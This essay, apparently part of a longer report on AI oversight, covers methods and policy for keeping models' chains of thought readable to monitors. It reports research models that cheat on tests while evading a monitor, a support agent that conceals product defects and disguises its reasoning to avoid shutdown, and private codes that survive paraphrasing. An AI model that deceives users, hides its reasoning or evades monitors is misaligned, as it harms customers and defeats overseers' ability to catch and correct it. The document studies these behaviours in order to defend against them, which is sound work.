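Suppose a customer asks whether a product has a known defect, and the model writes four chains of thought, each followed by an answer. In one chain, it writes that it will conceal the defect, then answers "no". This answer has a 90% probability after that chain but only 5% after each of the other three, in which the model decides to be honest. The average across all four is 26.25%, so the reward is ln(0.9/0.2625), or about 1.23. If all four chains contain only polite remarks and "no" has a 50% probability after each, the reward is ln 1 = 0.

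Anwar and colleagues cap the reward at the 75th percentile of each group of attempts, so chains of thought that are already informative get no extra reward for becoming more informative. Training therefore concentrates on the uninformative ones.

A model could also earn this reward with a private code, such as writing "blue" before every "no". The researchers therefore limit how far the trained model's outputs can move from what the original model would have produced after the same chain. They measure this distance with the χ² divergence, which for a one-word answer is the sum of (p − p₀)²/p₀ over the possible answers, where p₀ is the original probability and p the new one. If the original model says "no" half the time after "blue" and the trained model says it 95% of the time, the divergence is 2 × 0.45²/0.5 = 0.81, about twice the limit of 0.4 they used in two experiments. To earn the reward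 within the limit, the model has to use words that already led the original model to the same output.

### Three damaged models

The researchers tried the method on three models whose chains of thought had become less informative through other training. One was the GPT-OSS-120B model whose reasoning they had shortened with a length penalty. The method recovered over half of the lost monitorability on science questions, but only 23.6% on competition mathematics. The science result is uncertain because, in a comparison elsewhere in the paper, the retrained model scores 3.47 on those questions, slightly below its starting score of 3.48. The discrepancy may arise because those scores come from a separate grading.

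The second was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model trained to pass visible programming tests while evading a monitor. The third was a version of GPT-OSS-120B that acted as a customer-support agent. It had learned from invented documents to conceal product defects, and from further documents that a monitor read its reasoning and that it would be shut down if the monitor caught it. The model learned to disguise its reasoning even though no document contained an example of this.

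| | Programming, before | Programming, after | Customer support, before | Customer support, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model cheats or denies the defect | 86.3% | 26.6% | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Monitor catches it when it does | 1.4% | 37.4% | 39.5% | 93.1% |
| Model does it unnoticed | 85% | 17% | 34% | 2% |

The customer-support result is impressive, but in the programming case the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating. Its score on g-mean², the measure Guan and colleagues used, rose from about 0.01 to only about 0.36, while tossing a coin would score 0.25.

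Much of the improvement in programming came from the model cheating less. The share of correct programs rose from 11.2% to 48.6%, and the old model solved almost as many tasks (47.6%) when the researchers had it write code from the retrained model's reasoning. The retrained model had mostly switched to reasoning that leads to honest solutions, rather than continuing to cheat and admitting it. Developers would welcome that change, but it makes the experiment weaker evidence that the method can expose a model that continues to misbehave.

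The limit on divergence also mattered. Without it, the monitor caught 54.5% of the cheating programs but wrongly flagged 20.1% of the others, and only 20.7% of the programs were correct.

The method also helped with undamaged models. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, a monitor read part of a small reasoning model's chain and predicted whether the response would be safe. The method raised the monitor's accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe responses, from 60.5% to 70.2%. A probe that read the model's internal activations improved from 71.4% to 80.2%.

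### What the reward can't reach

A reward based on the mutual information between a model's chain of thought and its output can't exceed the uncertainty about the output. If a model answers 408 to 17 × 24 after any chain, every chain earns zero, whether or not it is informative. The reward is therefore weakest on tasks where the model reliably does the same thing whatever it writes, which are also the tasks where a model like GPT-6 Astra needs text least. It can strengthen a model's habit of writing informatively, but it can't make the model need the text.

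The training also uses more tokens, which adds to the monitorability tax. On the difficult science questions, the undamaged GPT-OSS-120B's average chain grew from 71 sentences to 115 under the looser of two divergence limits. The training also didn't remove the model's control over its text. After adjusting for length, the original model followed 3.2% of instructions about its reasoning and the shortened one followed 6.1%. After retraining, the rate was 6.0% or 7.0%, depending on the limit.

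All three damaged models were artificial, and none was close to Astra in ability. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether the gains would last through further training, especially training that rewards evading a monitor.

### Paraphrasing and separate networks

Developers could also have a second model reword the chain of thought during reinforcement learning, before the first model continues from it. Suppose the first model writes "blue" to remember the number 3. The second model changes it to "azure", the first model loses its intermediate result, and the attempt fails. If the first model writes "3" instead, the meaning survives the rewording, so training favours writing the number plainly.

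Fabien Roger's test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggests that paraphrasing need not reduce performance much, since the model did just as well with paraphrased reasoning. But paraphrasing a 10,000-token chain means generating roughly another 10,000 tokens, and a careless paraphrase can corrupt an equation or a variable name. Training with a paraphraser can also lead a model to develop codes that survive paraphrasing, as two models did in the experiment by Mathew and colleagues. Paraphrasing also has no effect on reasoning that the model doesn't write down.

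Separating a model's private reasoning from its supervised answer addresses spillover, in which training the answer also changes the reasoning. OpenAI's rule against grading the reasoning doesn't fully prevent this, because one network writes both. Anwar and colleagues' method has the same weakness. It applies the reward for informative text only to reasoning tokens and the limit on divergence only to answer tokens, but both adjust the same weights.

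A stricter separation would use one network to reason and a second to read that reasoning and write whatever users see. Penalties for answers that sound rude or reveal a broken rule would change only the second network, so they wouldn't train the first to reveal less in its reasoning. The first network would still need a reward for getting the task right.

Separating the networks is straightforward for a mathematics problem with a single answer at the end. An agent that sends 200 messages during a task would need 200 handovers between the networks, and each could lose information or add delay. Separation is therefore hardest in long agent tasks, where companies most want to monitor their models.

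### Norms without thresholds

Whether companies use any of these methods is up to them. The closest thing to a shared position is the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief: Chain of Thought Monitorability*, published in January 2026 by an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It recommends four norms:

- Develop standard monitorability evaluations and publish the results with each model.
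- All else equal, don't train chains of thought to "look nice".
- All else equal, prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning, until interpretability methods offer similar insight.
- Use monitorability scores when choosing algorithms, data and architectures.

Under the last norm, for example, a developer might reject a change that makes a model slightly more capable but makes its reasoning much harder to read.

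OpenAI has done a good deal to follow the first norm by releasing most of its test datasets and reporting Astra's poor results in detail. The architecture norm has had less visible effect. OpenAI's own industry body advised a preference for models that rely more on text. If Astra has recurrent depth, OpenAI released a model that relies on text somewhat less about seven months after that advice.

It's hard to say that OpenAI broke the norm, because the norm applies only when all else is equal, and it never is. A looped model is cheaper or more capable, and the Forum says that other considerations may override its recommendations. Its example is process supervision, in which developers grade a model's reasoning steps. This might improve safety even though it trains the text directly. Anwar and colleagues' method would need a similar exception, since the Forum wants developers to avoid training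 the chain of thought for anything except better outputs and actions.

The norms also make outside checks harder. The Forum doesn't recommend publishing raw chains of thought, because companies might then clean them up for the public. This is a good reason to keep them from customers, but unless somebody independent can read them, the public has to trust a company's own monitorability scores.

### Capping depth or requiring results

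A cap on opaque serial depth would be easier to enforce than a preference. If companies agreed on a cap of 30,000 by Redwood Research's count, the 100-layer network from the section on architectures could run all its layers three times before each token (a depth of 25,800) but not four times (34,400). A company could check this before training. The same cap would apply to looped and ordinary networks, which addresses the complaint that critics accept extra layers but object to loops.

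The drawback is that a cap on depth restricts only the architecture. If Astra became harder to monitor mainly because it was more intelligent, as OpenAI believes, a successor could be even harder to monitor without being any deeper.

The alternative is to require a result and let the company decide how to achieve it. One such proposal, discussed with Evan Hubinger of Anthropic in the forum exchange *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, would let a company use any combination of interpretability and monitoring to show that it can oversee its model. One commenter tentatively supports this over no commitment, but prefers a plain promise not to train neuralese models. The main argument is that a company tests for sabotage after it has trained the model, when it has spent the money and many employees want to release it. Safety staff then have to win an argument about ambiguous test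 results. With a ban on an architecture, the argument would come before training and concern a simpler question.

That argument is persuasive for large changes such as full neuralese, where the architecture removes the need for text. But better pretraining can also reduce that need gradually, without any specific design for a company to ban, so the company also needs a test that the finished model must pass.

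### OpenAI's limit and the perplexity proposal

OpenAI promised not to let monitoring degrade "beyond a limit", a commitment about results rather than architecture, but it had not defined the limit when it released Astra. A usable definition would specify the tests, what the monitor can see, and a minimum score. For example, it might require a monitor that reads the reasoning and the actions to catch 99% of sabotage attempts in a fixed set of tasks.

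Without a number for the limit, nobody outside the company can say whether GPT-6.2 Astra, which is better at evading monitoring, came close to it. thezvi sees no sign of a plan to reverse the trend, but accepts that monitors which also see the model's actions could still catch particular sabotage or escape attempts.

In a November 2026 post on OpenAI's website, Pachocki proposed limits that all developers would share and suggested basing them on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. They would then set the next limit.

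He didn't say where to set the first limit, but he expects further transformative capabilities and weaker monitoring at log-perplexities of about 0.68 to 0.70. Reaching that range from the model that began solving open mathematics problems would take about half as much improvement as there was from GPT-4 to that model.

Developers already measure perplexity, and it doesn't depend on how a model behaves when it notices a test. But it has several weaknesses, most of which Pachocki acknowledges. Companies train and test on different data. Two cooperating companies can use the same test set, as Microsoft did when it measured its own model on OpenAI's, but a company could still lower its score by training on more text like the test set. Nobody knows how low perplexity can go. Near the minimum, a small improvement may bring a large jump in intelligence, so limits at equal intervals could allow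 bigger and bigger jumps.

A perplexity limit restricts improvements in prediction but not increases in depth, which is its most important gap for readable reasoning. A company at the limit could still convert its model to use more loops, or train it to do more without text. A depth cap would leave improvements in prediction unrestricted, so the two would work better together than alone. Even then, a company could still train a model to leave things out of its text.

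### The collective-action problem

Suppose two companies both use readable models. If one switches to a cheaper opaque design, it takes 3 units of profit from the other, and the added danger harms each company by the equivalent of 2 units. The company that switches gains 1 unit overall, and its rival loses 5. If the rival switches too, it wins back the 3 units but adds another 2 units of harm to each company, so its loss falls to 4. Each company is better off switching whatever the other does, but if both switch, both end up 4 units worse off than before.

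An agreement can change this if it penalizes companies that break it. Say a company that breaks the agreement loses 5 units, perhaps in government contracts. Switching while the rival doesn't brings a net gain of 1, so a chance of detection above 20% is enough to deter it. But if the opaque design becomes so efficient that it takes 10 units from the rival, the net gain is 8, and even certain detection won't deter a company with only 5 to lose. Whether an agreement can last therefore depends heavily on the monitorability tax, which nobody can measure for neuralese until someone builds a competitive neuralese model.

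Companies could start by voluntarily committing to keep reasoning readable, which might be enough while doing so costs little. If it became expensive, a government could require monitorable reasoning in the most capable models, or refuse to buy models without it. Development might then move abroad, so countries would need an international agreement if readable reasoning cost far more than the alternatives.

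Temporary agreements could lead to a sudden jump in capabilities when they end. If companies kept to readable designs for several years and then abandoned them together, they could apply all the computing power they had built up to the newly allowed designs at once. However, the extra years of readable reasoning would give researchers time to develop other ways of overseeing models. The risk of a jump is a good reason to tie an agreement's end to a milestone, as Pachocki suggests, rather than to a date.

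Governments may be slow to help. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists President Trump's opposition, competition at home and abroad, and the pursuit of profit among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. In September, OpenAI promised in *AI policy window* to pursue a voluntary effort on standards with other leading developers, "with or without government support". A month later, the company agreed that preserving monitorability requires a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI.

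Anthropic and Google DeepMind have made broader proposals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants leading companies to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body in July, modelled on the US financial industry's self-regulatory body. According to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are discussing such a body to test advanced models before deployment.

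An AI developer could adopt a depth cap or a minimum monitorability score, but neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind seems to have publicly promised such a limit so far. Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced opaque serial depth at Google DeepMind, but their work doesn't commit the company to a specific cap.

### Letting outsiders check

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, argues that people now settle claims about model architecture by rumour. The dispute over Astra supports him, since the public learned of its recurrent depth from one unnamed source and OpenAI replied by giving a multiple of a figure it had never published. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI навчила Astra думати інакше*, citing *The Information*, adds that people at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been discussing similar techniques. Such a report can do harm whether or not it is accurate, because a company that believes its rivals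 are already looping their models has less reason to avoid doing the same.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* is meant to replace rumour with independently verified reports. Companies would work with outside evaluators to publish the rough distribution of opaque serial depth across all their near-frontier models. They would also disclose enough for outside scientists to judge whether copies of a model can communicate in a form that people can't read. Agents increasingly work in groups, and even if each model had a low depth, 1,000 copies that pass vectors to each other could still reason together in a form that people can't read.

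An auditor could verify a depth figure from the model's code and publish only the number, so the company wouldn't have to reveal its design. With wider access, the auditor could also read raw chains of thought and check what the graders see during training, which might catch accidental grading earlier.

Amodei has proposed roughly this kind of access, with offices, badges and company laptops for outside evaluators. Anthropic has committed to this without waiting for others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would follow.

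Evaluators inside a company also depend on employees who feel free to talk to them. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Understanding AI reports that the three connect their dismissal with their push to preserve monitorability. OpenAI says that they violated its policies on sensitive information and that raising safety concerns played no part in the decision, according to a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

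Clear rules about outside contact would help auditors whichever account is right. In a letter quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the three researchers ask OpenAI to set out how employees may work with external safety organisations. OpenAI said on 9 October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.
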